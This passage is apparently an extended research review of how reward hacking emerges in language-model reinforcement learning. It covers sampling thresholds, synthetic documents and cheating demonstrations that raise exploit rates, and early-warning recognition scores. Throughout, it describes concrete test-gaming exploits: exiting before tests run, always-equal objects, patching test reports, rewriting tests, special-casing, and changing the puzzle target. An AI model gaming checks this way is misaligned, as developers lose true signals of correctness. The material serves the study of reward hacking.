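The formulas above treat probabilities as smooth quantities, but a trainer works with a finite number of rollouts. kalomaze's *RL Learning with LoRA* describes a batch of 4,096 in Prime Intellect's trainer as 512 prompts with eight rollouts each. If Li's batch size also counts rollouts, each of her runs produced 12,800 rollouts.

At a constant rate of 0.16%, an exploit would appear about 20 times in 12,800 rollouts, with the first appearance after about five steps on average. An exploit with a rate of one in ten million would have about a 0.1% chance of appearing at all, even though the model could carry it out and the grader would reward it just as much.

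This produces a threshold that doesn't depend on whether a model can perform the exploit. Suppose an exploit's starting rate rises tenfold with every tenfold increase in model size, from one in ten million at 100 million parameters to one in a thousand at a trillion. The rate rises steadily, but the chance of seeing the exploit at least once in 12,800 rollouts goes from 0.1% for the smallest model to 1%, 12%, 72% and nearly 100% for the next four. A researcher who trained one model of each size would probably see reward hacking only in the large ones, and might well conclude that the small models lacked the ability.

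More training can distinguish between the two explanations. With a hundred times as many rollouts, the 12% chance becomes a near certainty, and the threshold moves down to smaller models. But extra rollouts don't help a model that cannot perform the exploit.

After an exploit first appears, it also needs time to spread, and in Li's short runs this was a tighter limit than the wait for a first appearance. Under the square-root formula, with the constant from "forgotten", an exploit reaches 50% within 100 steps only if its starting rate is above about one in 800. The model would have produced "Tuesday" within the first few steps, so most of the delay came from the slow climb afterwards.

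Dynamic sampling, which Bay and Yearick describe, can accidentally make an exploit spread faster. The method discards groups whose rollouts all have the same score and draws new ones until it has enough groups with mixed scores. In their simulation it learned fastest but used 3.5 times as many rollouts. On a task that the model cannot solve honestly, the only mixed groups are those in which some rollouts succeeded by an exploit. The trainer would keep sampling until it found these groups, then train only on them.

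### How knowledge could move the threshold

A word is an unusually easy exploit to find by chance because a single choice earns the reward. Tampering with a test may take several steps, such as finding the test file, working out how it reports success, changing it, and keeping the rest of the program running. If the grader rewards only the complete sequence, the model has to perform every step by chance before training can reinforce any of them.

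If an exploit has five steps and a model with no pretrained knowledge of it takes each step with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, the model's starting rate for the whole sequence is about one in 3.2 million. A second model of the same size and skill, whose pretraining data described the exploit, might also take the first step with a probability of 5%, but then take each of the remaining four with a probability of 90%. Its starting rate is about 3.3%, roughly 100,000 times as high. In a batch of 128 rollouts, the second model would use the exploit about four times before any reinforcement learning, while the first would probably never find it in a run of 12,800 rollouts.

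These numbers are invented, and real steps are rarely independent. Still, the example shows how pretraining could remove a sampling threshold without making the model better at any individual step.

Real exploits can spread slowly even in models pretrained on a large amount of text. EleutherAI found that Qwen 3, an open model from Alibaba, was slow to learn to exploit flawed coding tasks during reinforcement learning.

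### Whether rarity has a floor

Li concludes that there is "no rarity floor for hacks", and that any exploit with a nonzero probability will eventually be amplified. This is true in the simple model if training lasts long enough, because every formula above gives a finite time to spread for any starting rate above zero.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* derives an equation for the success probability after each round of GRPO, provided that the starting model succeeds with a probability above zero. In that equation, a single round raises the log-odds of success more when success is rarer, whereas in the yes/no model the push is weak when success is rare. The two differ because the equation assumes that each round finds the best possible policy, as if the trainer had seen every response. Rare exploits spread slowly in practice because the trainer seldom samples them.

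The rarest word in Li's experiments appeared about once in 640 responses, so a developer who sampled 1,000 responses before training would have a 79% chance of seeing it. The experiments show that an exploit too rare to attract much attention can take over within about 100 steps. They do not cover exploits that appear once in a million responses, which would take far longer both to first appear in training and to spread.

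Theory from 2025 puts the limit on firmer ground. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study how much a training algorithm depends on what the base model, the model as it stands before reinforcement learning, already tends to produce. They measure this with a coverage coefficient:

C = the largest value of π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x), over all prompts x and responses y

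Here π_ref is the base model and π* is the best policy under the reward. Informally, C is the number of responses one must draw from the base model to get a high reward by chance. The ratio of the final rate to the starting rate is about 320 for an exploit that goes from 0.16% to 50%, and five million for one that reaches 50% from one in ten million.

An algorithm that learns only from what the model samples must score at least on the order of C responses, or exp(R/β) if that is smaller, where R is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of a penalty for straying from the base model. Algorithms that deliberately seek out varied responses can learn from far fewer scored responses, however poor the coverage. But Foster and colleagues prove that even these algorithms must draw at least on the order of C or exp(R/β) samples from the model, whichever is smaller. The proof covers a simplified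 class of policies, roughly equivalent to training only a language model's last layer.

C can grow with each step of a long exploit, because the steps' probabilities multiply. Foster and colleagues also show that, under stronger assumptions, an algorithm that explores one step at a time can depend on the coverage of single steps instead of whole responses. A grader that gave partial credit for each stage of an exploit would probably have a similar effect, since training could reinforce the first stage before the model ever completed the last.

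The penalty β can create a true floor, a starting rate below which an exploit stays rare. Under an ordinary reward without group normalisation, the best policy multiplies the odds of a response that earns 1, relative to one that earns 0, by exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 when β is 0.1. An exploit that starts at 0.16% can then reach 97%, but one that starts at one in ten million ends at about 0.2% however long training lasts. A weaker penalty lowers the floor, and with no penalty there is no floor.

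Honest solutions may also stop a rare exploit from spreading, an effect that Li's design largely excludes. A model can write a good story that contains "Tuesday" and collect both rewards, whereas code that special-cases a test replaces an honest solution and earns the same score. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. In this analysis, training without a penalty for straying from the base model settles on whichever successful strategies were most likely at the start. If 20% of a model's initial attempts pass the tests with honest code and 0.1% pass by special-casing, with equal reward, the honest solutions should become more common and displace the exploit.

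To look for new strategies in practice, Cheng and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics, then compared 16 responses from before training with 16 from after it on each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that none of the 16 earlier responses to the same question had used. On one programming question, 11 of the 16 later responses used binary search, while none of the earlier ones had.

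Reinforcement learning did not necessarily invent those strategies. A strategy with a starting rate of 4% has about an even chance of being absent from 16 samples, so training could have amplified something the model already did occasionally. The same applies to exploits. A developer who finds no special-casing in 16 responses and later sees it everywhere has learned little about whether the model invented it during training.

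## Documents and demonstrations: adding knowledge of exploits before reinforcement learning

Li's planted words show how much an exploit's starting rate matters, but not where a real exploit's starting rate comes from. One possible source is text from the model's earlier training. To test this, researchers train a model on material about particular exploits, then run reinforcement learning on tasks where those exploits earn reward.

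The training material can be synthetic documents, which only discuss an exploit, or demonstrations, which are complete answers that cheat on a task. Demonstrations use the same format the model will use during reinforcement learning. Training on them directly raises the probability of cheating on similar tasks, while training on documents directly raises only the probability of writing similar documents. It may or may not change how the model behaves when it writes programs.

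### Seventy thousand documents about three exploits

In March 2026, Golechha and colleagues used open-weight models and about 70,000 synthetic documents to repeat an Anthropic experiment. The documents imitated news articles, research papers and blog posts, and covered three exploits in coding tasks. In the first, a program exits and signals success before any test has run. In the second, it returns an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with. In the third, it changes the testing software's settings so that failed tests appear as passes.

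The four models were Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with 20 and 120 billion. After training on the documents, the models went through a short stage of supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, then reinforcement learning on competitive programming problems. Golechha and colleagues chose problems so hard that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. The prompt did not mention the three exploits, but all of them worked.

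Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) built a similar collection at Meta for *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They started with seven facts, three of which described the same exploits. A language model proposed 50 types of document for each fact and ten ideas for each type, then wrote up each idea 20 times. This produced up to 70,000 documents, of which 49,152 remained after filtering. Six of the seven facts also stated that the conduct was misaligned, meaning contrary to what developers want, so a model that learned about the exploits from this collection would also have learned that they were misaligned.

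### Knowing about an exploit and being inclined to use it

When Golechha and colleagues asked general questions about reward hacking, the document-trained models mentioned the three exploits 25–30% of the time, compared with 0–7% for the original models. But on exploitable coding tasks with no hints in the prompt, before any reinforcement learning, the document-trained models used the exploits at a rate above zero but "still extremely small". The original models never used them.

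Mild encouragement in the prompt made the document-trained models exploit more. When the prompt described the exploits in full, Olmo models trained on the documents generally used them no more often than Olmo models that were not. We would expect this if the documents had mainly supplied information, since the prompt now gave both groups that information. The GPT-OSS models trained on the documents still exploited more than those that were not, even with the full description, so the documents must have changed something besides their knowledge, perhaps their willingness to exploit.

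A model may recognise an exploit that it would never mention, so how often it mentions one is an imperfect measure of what it knows. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues asked the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B six two-choice questions about whether the three exploits were reward hacks or legitimate techniques, 48 times each. The model identified them as reward hacks before reinforcement learning and without having read the synthetic documents. The "uninformed" models in these experiments therefore already have some knowledge of the exploits. For these models, synthetic documents may mainly make an exploit easier to recall, rather than teach it.

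An Anthropic experiment from January 2025 separates knowledge from inclination more cleanly. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues created two collections of documents about Claude, Anthropic's model. One collection portrays Claude as exploiting its reward whenever it can, and the other portrays it as never doing so. Both use words related to reward hacking about equally often, and neither contains a demonstration.

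The researchers then gave the models office-style tasks that slightly encouraged exploitation, such as writing a glowing review of a phone from its specifications. The largest model's rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the documents about an exploiting Claude, and fell to 3.5% after training on the documents about an honest one. For a separate model, Claude Haiku, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second. Familiarity with reward hacking cannot explain why the rates moved in opposite directions, because both groups of models were trained on a great deal of text about it. The two sets of documents differed in how they described Claude's behavior.

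The collections differed in size (149.9 million tokens against 92.3 million), but most of the change came within the first 59 million, so the imbalance probably matters little. The measure is loose because some of its criteria, such as whether a description uses pretentious language, would flag an honest but clumsy answer. Two of the models also did not fit the pattern. The second-largest did not exploit more after training on the documents that encouraged it, and the smallest did not exploit less after training on the others.

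A stricter test used simple Python problems and showed every model the grading code in the prompt, with comments that pointed out the code's flaw. Before this test, the Haiku models had also gone through a light round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of their answers. The model trained on documents about an exploiting Claude tried to overwrite the test in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model without documents and 0.01% for the one trained on documents about an honest Claude. Only the model trained on documents about an exploiting Claude succeeded, in 0.03% of cases.

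These rates are tiny and must come from few events, but the difference between 0.03% and zero could be large for reinforcement learning. At a constant 0.03%, a run of 12,800 rollouts, which appears to be the length of Li's runs, would contain about four successful overwrites for training to reinforce.

### Which models went on to exploit

In Golechha and colleagues' study, both Olmo models learned to exploit the tests during reinforcement learning, each in both of its runs, while neither GPT-OSS model did. But when the prompt described the exploits, all four models learned them under most training settings, even though the prompt also prohibited their use.

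This rules out the simplest explanation for the GPT-OSS results, that the models were unable to carry out the exploits. Size doesn't explain the results either, since the smallest model in the study learned to exploit from documents alone and the largest did not. The grader rewarded the same behaviour in every case, but the GPT-OSS models apparently attempted it too rarely for training to reinforce it.

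The Olmo models also received the documents before any training as assistants, whereas GPT-OSS received them after OpenAI had finished training it, including with reinforcement learning. That earlier training may have made honest attempts too habitual for the documents to change. Even so, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov got GPT-OSS 120B to learn exploits without documents, on a more varied set of tasks.

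Golechha and colleagues had to encourage more exploration than they had used with descriptions in the prompt to get even the document-trained Olmo models to exploit at all. They used larger groups of rollouts and raised the limit on how much a single round of training can increase a token's probability.

Both changes favour rare behaviour. Suppose an exploit appears in 0.1% of rollouts. A group of eight contains it 0.8% of the time and a group of 32 about 3%. If it is the only success in its group, its advantage is 2.65 in the smaller group and 5.57 in the larger one. The limit on increases matters for a similar reason. If each round could raise a token's probability by 20% of its current value, going from 0.1% to 50% would take about 34 rounds even at full speed. With a limit of 28% it would take about 25. A common token has much less far to climb. (These group sizes and limits are illustrations,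 not the study's settings.)

So the documents seem to have made the exploits only barely learnable in training. A description in the prompt was far more effective than 70,000 articles, presumably because the model reads it right before every attempt. The comparison slightly favors the documents, since they were helped by extra exploration.

Golechha and colleagues disabled the exploits in their comparison runs, so it is unclear whether the Olmo models would have found them without any documents. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues address this question with other models. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 and 14 billion parameters, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on their documents, then applied clean instruction tuning and 500 steps of GRPO with no hints in the prompt. All four models learned to exploit.

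They also trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma 3 12B with either the documents or reinforcement learning left out. These versions rarely passed even the weak tests. Every successful exploit passes those tests, so successful exploits must have been rare in both cases.

| | No reinforcement learning | 500 steps of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | (starting point) | Rarely passes the weak tests |
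| Documents about the exploits | Rarely passes the weak tests | Learns to pass them by exploiting |

This is the best evidence here that text alone can bring an exploit within a model's reach, since neither the models' size nor the grader changed. A sampling threshold would produce this result.

Another possible explanation is that the documents made the models worse at honest work, so exploits faced less competition from honest solutions. Hu, Wright and colleagues found that their own document training reduced the share of Python functions that models got right. The effect was probably small here, because honest solutions to problems this hard were scarce anyway. Training a third version on an equal quantity of documents about something else, such as gardening, would show how much of the result depends on the documents' subject.

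The training data was also much more concentrated than anything a model would see in ordinary pretraining. Golechha and colleagues trained only on synthetic documents, about 150 million tokens of them, after the models had finished learning from the web. Real discussions of weak tests are scattered through trillions of tokens, although they include things that these documents lack, such as working code.

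### Approval, warnings and the choice of exploit

Documents can also make exploitation start earlier in a model that sometimes learns to exploit without them. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. They then ran reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that a correct program would fail. Nearly every run with the documents learned to exploit after 10 to 15 steps, whereas some runs without them never did.

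Jose and Stastny attribute the faster onset to both the facts in the documents and the documents' approving tone. The tone may have contributed more, because they report that both models had the same reinforcement learning, with hints about the exploits in the prompt, so even the model without documents had the basic information.

The documents do not have to approve of the exploits, however. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues' documents presented the exploits as misaligned, and all four of their models still learned to exploit. An informal *research note on negated reward hacking* (2026) tested documents that began and ended with warnings that their contents were false. After training on them, Qwen3-30B-A3B mentioned the exploits far more often than it had originally, as it did after training on the same documents without warnings. In reinforcement learning, the model did not exploit in the two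 runs without documents, and it exploited more, though unevenly, in runs with either kind of document.

Two runs per group are too few to establish that warnings do so little, and therefore that a developer who wants to keep exploits out of a model's repertoire gains nothing from pretraining data that condemns them. In the note's runs without documents, the model also spent most of its steps learning to keep its reasoning short, as the prompt required, while the document-trained models followed that rule better from the start. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore have nothing to do with knowledge of exploits.

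The models in the note mostly special-cased the tests instead of using the exploits they had read about. In one response, the model mentioned the documented trick with the special object but dismissed it as unnecessary. Special-casing was easier on these problems, and a model hardly needs to read about it to think of it.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues also saw variation, though all their models had read the same documents. Gemma and Llama mostly ended the program early, while the larger Qwen model mostly changed how the testing software reported failures. Both Qwen models also used some special-casing, which was not one of the three exploits in the documents. What a model has read is therefore a poor guide to which exploit it will use most. Detectors written only for the three documented exploits would have missed most of the exploitation in the note.

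### What later training removes

The assistant training that normally comes between pretraining and reinforcement learning on code might wash out whatever the documents did.

Hu, Wright and colleagues tested several versions of this training on their Haiku models. Some used supervised fine-tuning on conversations, and others used reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Every realistic version reduced attempts to overwrite the Python tests to zero or close to it. Some milder effects remained. On the office-style tasks, models trained on documents in which Claude used exploits still used them slightly more after every kind of training, although some of these differences could be noise. Sycophancy on political questions also remained higher or lower, depending on the documents, after every method except supervised fine-tuning on Anthropic's production data. The researchers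 expect that a real developer, who would apply both kinds of training in sequence, would remove more of these effects.

They then took models that rarely reasoned about seeking reward after supervised fine-tuning and trained them with reinforcement learning, using a grader that accepted both honest answers and exploits. All the models exploited more by the end, whichever documents they had been trained on. But those trained on documents about Claude using exploits reasoned about maximising reward substantially more often than the others. The tests before reinforcement learning had not detected this effect of the documents.

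Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues found something similar. After the documents and before reinforcement learning, they trained their models on 50,000 ordinary conversations, filtered to remove any that contained terms related to the exploits, but the exploits still spread. A low rate of exploit use after clean training is therefore weak evidence that an exploit is gone, because the model may still know it and need only a few rewarded attempts to start using it more.

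### Demonstrations that slipped through a filter

Demonstrations are a more direct way to raise an exploit's starting rate, and they can enter training data by accident. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code*, using the Countdown game, in which a player combines a set of numbers to reach a target. The model receives a file with the puzzle and a file with the test that checks its answer, and returns edited versions of both. It can write a correct expression, or change the test or the puzzle. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original puzzle, which a computer can check exactly.

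Khalifa and colleagues first ran reinforcement learning on eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, without demonstrations. Two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit, and the other six got better at the puzzles.

The demonstrations came from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 of its attempts and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, a common way to select training data. When o4-mini could not find a solution, it occasionally rewrote the test to accept anything. These attempts also passed the filter, so about 187 traces in the final set (1.2%) showed unprompted cheating.

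After fine-tuning on this set, the six models that had not exploited before still had exploitation rates close to zero. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, both among the six, reached rates of 80–90%, and in the final evaluation they exceeded 96%. Exploitation began to climb within about 100 training steps.

A cheating rate of 1.2% is high enough for GRPO to reinforce, though it looks negligible to a person reading samples. If the fine-tuned model cheated as often as its demonstrations did, about one in eleven groups of eight rollouts would contain at least one cheating attempt.

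To check whether the cheating traces were responsible, Khalifa and colleagues removed them and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct again in the same way. Exploitation stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the true reward settled at about 0.78, higher than under any of the countermeasures they tried. This comparison is stronger than any in the document studies because the two training sets were nearly identical but led to very different outcomes.

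The demonstrations may also have determined how the model cheated. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen them, cheated, it almost always rewrote the test to accept any answer. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, left the test untouched and changed the target. Given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, it worked out that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175, then changed the target to 175.

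A model can stumble on the exploit of moving the target while trying to solve the puzzle, since it already has an expression with the wrong value and a file it is allowed to edit. Rewriting the checker requires no arithmetic, but the model has to think of attacking the test. However, the two models differ in size, and Khalifa and colleagues do not compare which exploit the same model chooses with and without demonstrations, so the choice could also be due to the model.

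The cheating also spread to other tasks, where it took a different form. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, Khalifa and colleagues had another language model judge which of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheating. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share judged to be cheating rose from 3% in the original model to 38% after demonstrations and reinforcement learning on Countdown. The model cheated on these problems by special-casing the visible tests, which the Countdown demonstrations had not shown.

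### A small model with a stronger prior

Some models exploited little even after exposure to the 1.2% set. Llama 3.1 8B's exploit rate stayed near zero, and those of two smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B, stayed below 20%. Taken alone, the smaller models' results suggest a capacity threshold between 4 and 7 billion parameters, with Llama 3.1 8B as an exception.

Khalifa and colleagues then made the demonstrations more concentrated by building sets of exactly 2,000 traces, of which 5%, 10% or 20% contained cheating. They trained three of the smaller models on each set. Llama 3.2 3B, which had stayed below 20%, now reached about 80% with all three sets, and it got there sooner when the share of cheating was higher.

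| Fine-tuning data | Cheating traces | Honest traces | Llama 3.2 3B's exploitation rate after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% of 15,599 | about 187 | about 15,412 | below 20% |
| 5% of 2,000 | 100 | 1,900 | about 80% |
| 10% of 2,000 | 200 | 1,800 | about 80% |
| 20% of 2,000 | 400 | 1,600 | about 80% |

The model was therefore always large enough to perform the exploit and to learn it from reward. Giving it more knowledge of the exploit before reinforcement learning produced a result that had seemed to require a larger model. At least for this exploit, size and prior knowledge can partly substitute for each other, so a threshold measured at one level of prior knowledge will not hold at another.

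By the table's counts, however, the 5% set contained fewer cheating traces than the original set, yet it led to far more exploitation. It also had only about an eighth as many honest traces. A model that has seen 15,000 honest solutions should be better at the puzzles when reinforcement learning starts, so cheating has less advantage over solving them honestly. The jump from below 20% to about 80% therefore reflects both a stronger inclination to cheat and weaker training in honest solving.

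Within the 2,000-trace sets this problem mostly disappears, because the number of honest traces changes only from 1,900 to 1,600. The share of cheating traces still mattered in these sets. With 5% cheating traces, exploitation levelled off at about 19% in Qwen2.5-3B and 40% in Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. With 10% or 20%, both models reached between 45% and 52%. Going from 10% to 20% added little, so the effect of adding more cheating traces seems to level off quickly.

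Surprisingly, Qwen2.5-3B's exploitation rate reached about 60% after reinforcement learning with no demonstrations, but only 19% when it first trained on demonstrations of which 5% showed cheating. The other 95% most likely taught it to solve the puzzles. Demonstrations that include a little cheating can reduce exploitation if the model would have found an exploit anyway and had more to learn from the honest examples.

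Model size is also confounded with training method in this study. Khalifa and colleagues updated all the weights of the models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, but trained those with 7 to 8 billion using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Updating all the weights on 15,000 mostly honest solutions could have strengthened the small models' tendency to solve problems honestly, which would lower their exploitation for reasons unrelated to size.

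The results across model families give little support to a common threshold. In the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, the 3-billion-parameter model exploited without demonstrations, but the 7-billion-parameter model needed them. The larger Qwen3 model exploited far more than the smaller one after demonstrations, while the larger Llama model exploited less than the smaller one. A fairer test would train every model size by the same method, keep the number of honest traces fixed, and vary only the number of cheating traces.

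Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues compared two models from the same family, using the same method and documents. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B began using its main exploit later than the 14-billion-parameter version and used it less often. This fits the idea that capacity still matters when knowledge is equal, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

Their results also include Llama 3.1 8B, whose rate of exploitation had stayed near zero after the Countdown demonstrations. After training on documents and then on hard programming problems, it learned to end programs early before the tests could fail. The exploit, the task and the quantity of text all differed from Countdown, so it is impossible to tell which of these made the difference. But the model's apparent resistance to reward hacking in Countdown was not fixed by its size.

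## A size threshold in pretrained coding models

In the Countdown experiments, Llama 3.2 3B seemed too small to exploit heavily until it trained on a higher share of cheating demonstrations. Size may matter more for exploits that depend on knowing how testing software works. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on the same coding tasks, with the same reward and training budget. By the end of training, the 1.5B model exploited the tests in 8% of rollouts, the 7B model in 48% and the 14B model in 65%, a pattern the paper calls "threshold-like".

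The proxy reward came from an incomplete set of tests, and the true reward came from a stricter grader. A program could exploit the tests in the same three ways as in the document experiments, by returning an object that compares equal to anything, changing the test reports or exiting early. The prompt mentioned none of these exploits, so the models could only have learned them in earlier training or found them by chance during reinforcement learning.

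Three sizes are very few for locating a threshold. The exploitation rate rose by 40 percentage points over the 2.2 or so doublings from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, or about 18 points per doubling, and by 17 points over the single doubling from 7 to 14 billion. The three results therefore lie almost exactly on a straight line when size is plotted on a logarithmic scale. A sudden jump somewhere between 1.5 and 7 billion would fit them equally well, because there are no results between those sizes. Testing the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 could help to distinguish the two possibilities. Its rate would be about 26% if the straight line holds, but near 8% if there is a threshold above 3 billion. The results also do not show whether the rate levels off in larger models, since they stop at 14 billion and Qwen2.5 goes up to at least 32 billion.

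The result seems to hold beyond Qwen. Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, OLMo and Llama 3 families all ended with exploitation rates between 45% and 50%. These rates varied far less than in Countdown, where models of similar size ranged from almost no exploitation to over 96%.

### Recognising an exploit before using it

Beigi and colleagues think reinforcement learning on a flawed reward teaches a model to reason about its grader before it starts exploiting the grader. They measured three abilities: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the grader will accept it, and explaining how it could pass without being correct. At each stage of training, they showed the model a programming task with a finished solution and asked a separate question to test each ability. Two other language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers from 0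 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as success. On a sample of 300 answers, human reviewers agreed with these ratings about 93% of the time.

In the main run, success at judging correctness passed 25% at about step 27, success at predicting the grader's verdict at about step 47, and success at explaining the gap at about step 103. The exploitation rate did not reach 25% and stay there until about step 164. It finished near 65%, which matches the figure for the 14-billion-parameter model.

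The order may partly reflect the difficulty of the questions. To score 4 on the third question, the model has to describe a specific mechanism, which it can hardly do without seeing that the grader would accept the solution. The same order could appear in a model whose general ability to analyse code improved steadily.

The model's reasoning about a fixed set of exploiting solutions changed too. Between steps 40 and 200, it went from defending them as correct 82% of the time to 14%, and from acknowledging that they were wrong 11% of the time to 74%. However, about a third of the mechanisms the model could explain when asked did not appear in its reasoning during training, so a developer who read only that reasoning would have underestimated how much the model recognised.

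The share of solutions that satisfied the true reward peaked at 49% near step 100 and ended at 12%. It began to fall well before outright exploits took over. At first, programs that passed the weak tests but only partly solved the task replaced correct ones.

### An early warning, and what it depends on

Beigi and colleagues combined the three tests into a recognition score, the share of exploiting solutions on which the model passes all three. They checked whether this score could predict exploitation, using 200 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from before exploitation took hold. The table gives the exploitation rate twenty steps after each checkpoint.

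| Exploitation rate at the checkpoint | Low recognition score | Medium recognition score | High recognition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Models that initially exploited less than 5% of the time but had a high recognition score reached a 37% exploitation rate within twenty steps, while models that started at 15–30% with a low score reached only 25%. A developer who tracked exploitation alone would have wrongly expected the second group to end up exploiting more.

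The forecast is impressive, but part of its accuracy may come from how long each checkpoint had trained. The recognition score and the exploitation rate both rise during a run, so among checkpoints that rarely exploit, those with high scores are likely to come from later steps, closer to the point where exploitation takes over. When every run uses similar settings, a forecast based only on the step number might do nearly as well. Checkpoints from the same run also resemble each other, so 200 of them provide much less evidence than 200 separate runs would.

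The true reward started falling at about step 100, which gave a simpler and earlier warning than the recognition score. At about step 124, some 40 steps before exploitation took hold, that score passed 35%, the level Beigi and colleagues use as an illustrative alarm. Tracking the true reward requires a better grader than the one used in training, but so does the recognition test, which has to identify solutions that pass the weak tests and fail the task.

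The recognition test also requires examples of the exploits in advance, and it shows them to the model already finished. EleutherAI's indicator instead estimates how likely the model is to start reasoning towards an exploit on its own. This comes closer to measuring an exploit's starting rate, although it too requires examples of such reasoning.

Another experiment showed that a high recognition score leads to exploitation only if the reward allows it. At about step 180, when the model was exploiting in 40% of rollouts, Beigi and colleagues made several copies of it and continued training each with a different reward. In the copy trained on the true reward, exploitation fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the model could still explain the exploits, and its recognition score stayed at about 73%.

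After 80 steps, the researchers gave this copy the flawed reward again. Exploitation returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. Surviving knowledge of the exploits may have sped up their return, but the copy was also still using them in 3% of rollouts. In the square-root model of how Li's planted words spread, an exploit that starts at 3% reaches 25% about 7.5 times as fast as one that starts at 0.09%. If the original model's starting rate was near 0.09%, that difference alone would explain the whole speed-up.

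The researchers then trained three more copies of the model, each with two of the weaknesses fixed and a different one left open. Each copy switched to the exploit that still worked. After sixty steps, the exploitation rate was 61% where the always-equal object still worked, 54% where the model could still change the test reports, and 49% where it could still exit early. In each copy, 85% to 91% of the exploits used the remaining weakness. The copies came from a model that already exploited often, so these results don't show whether an inexperienced model would have found each exploit if it were the only one available.

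Evidence also comes from the model's internal activity, where Beigi and colleagues found patterns that corresponded to the three abilities. Removing these patterns lowered exploitation by 26 percentage points and barely changed the model's accuracy on coding tasks without the flawed grader, which went from 61% to 59%. The removal mostly led to more ordinary failures rather than correct solutions.

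### Whether the small model lacked the ability

The 1.5-billion-parameter model finished with a recognition score of 10%, compared with 62% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 78% for the largest. Beigi and colleagues point out that exploitation became common only in models that could also recognise exploits. The smallest model may not have been capable enough to understand them. But recognising a finished exploit is easier than inventing one, and a free-form explanation tests a model's writing as well as its knowledge. A small model might know that exiting early will make a program pass, yet explain this too vaguely to score 4.

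The format of the question makes a large difference. Given two-choice questions, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model classified the same three kinds of exploit as reward hacks before any reinforcement learning. But in Beigi and colleagues' main run, the model needed about 100 steps before it could explain an exploit in a quarter of its answers. A reward is only a number and contains no facts about testing software, so training probably made existing knowledge easier to retrieve.

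One of the copies from step 180 supports the same conclusion. Its recognition score fell from 74% to about 15% during 70 steps of training on random rewards. It is unlikely to have lost its knowledge of how test reports work so quickly, although the training may also have damaged its general ability to analyse code.

Recognition also fails to predict how much a model exploits when models differ in other ways. After training, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B had the highest recognition score in the comparison, 82%, but exploited in only 48% of rollouts. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had a slightly lower recognition score and exploited in 65%. Beigi and colleagues suggest that Llama's safety training made it exploit less.

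The smallest model's 8% exploitation rate also needs an explanation, because most of Li's planted words took over from much lower rates. If the model really used an exploit in 8% of rollouts, about half of all groups of eight would contain one for training to reinforce, so a shortage of examples would be a poor explanation for why exploitation stayed low.

Most of that 8% may have been accidental. Beigi and colleagues counted a rollout as an exploit if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy reward and below 0.1 on the true reward. An ordinary faulty program can meet both conditions when the tests are incomplete. EleutherAI found this with Qwen3 4B, whose genuine attempts at a solution often passed inadequate tests despite mishandling unusual cases. Such a mistake on one problem does not help with the next, so training has little to reinforce. If this is what happened, the smallest model seldom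 or never used the three exploits. It may have lacked the skill, or it may equally never have generated the idea of using them.

Retraining the 1.5-billion-parameter model with the exploits described in the prompt would help show whether it was unable to carry them out or only failed to find them.

Training length also matters. Even in the main run, exploitation did not settle above 25% until about step 164. A study that stopped at step 150 would have reported a lower rate and might have placed the threshold above 14 billion parameters. The size sweep used a single training budget, so it cannot show whether more steps or rollouts would have let the smallest model catch up.

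The same exploits can also fail to spread in a large model. Hu and colleagues' Qwen2.5-Coder-14B rarely passed even the weak tests without synthetic documents, but Beigi and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model learned to exploit without any. This suggests that 14 billion parameters are not enough in general.

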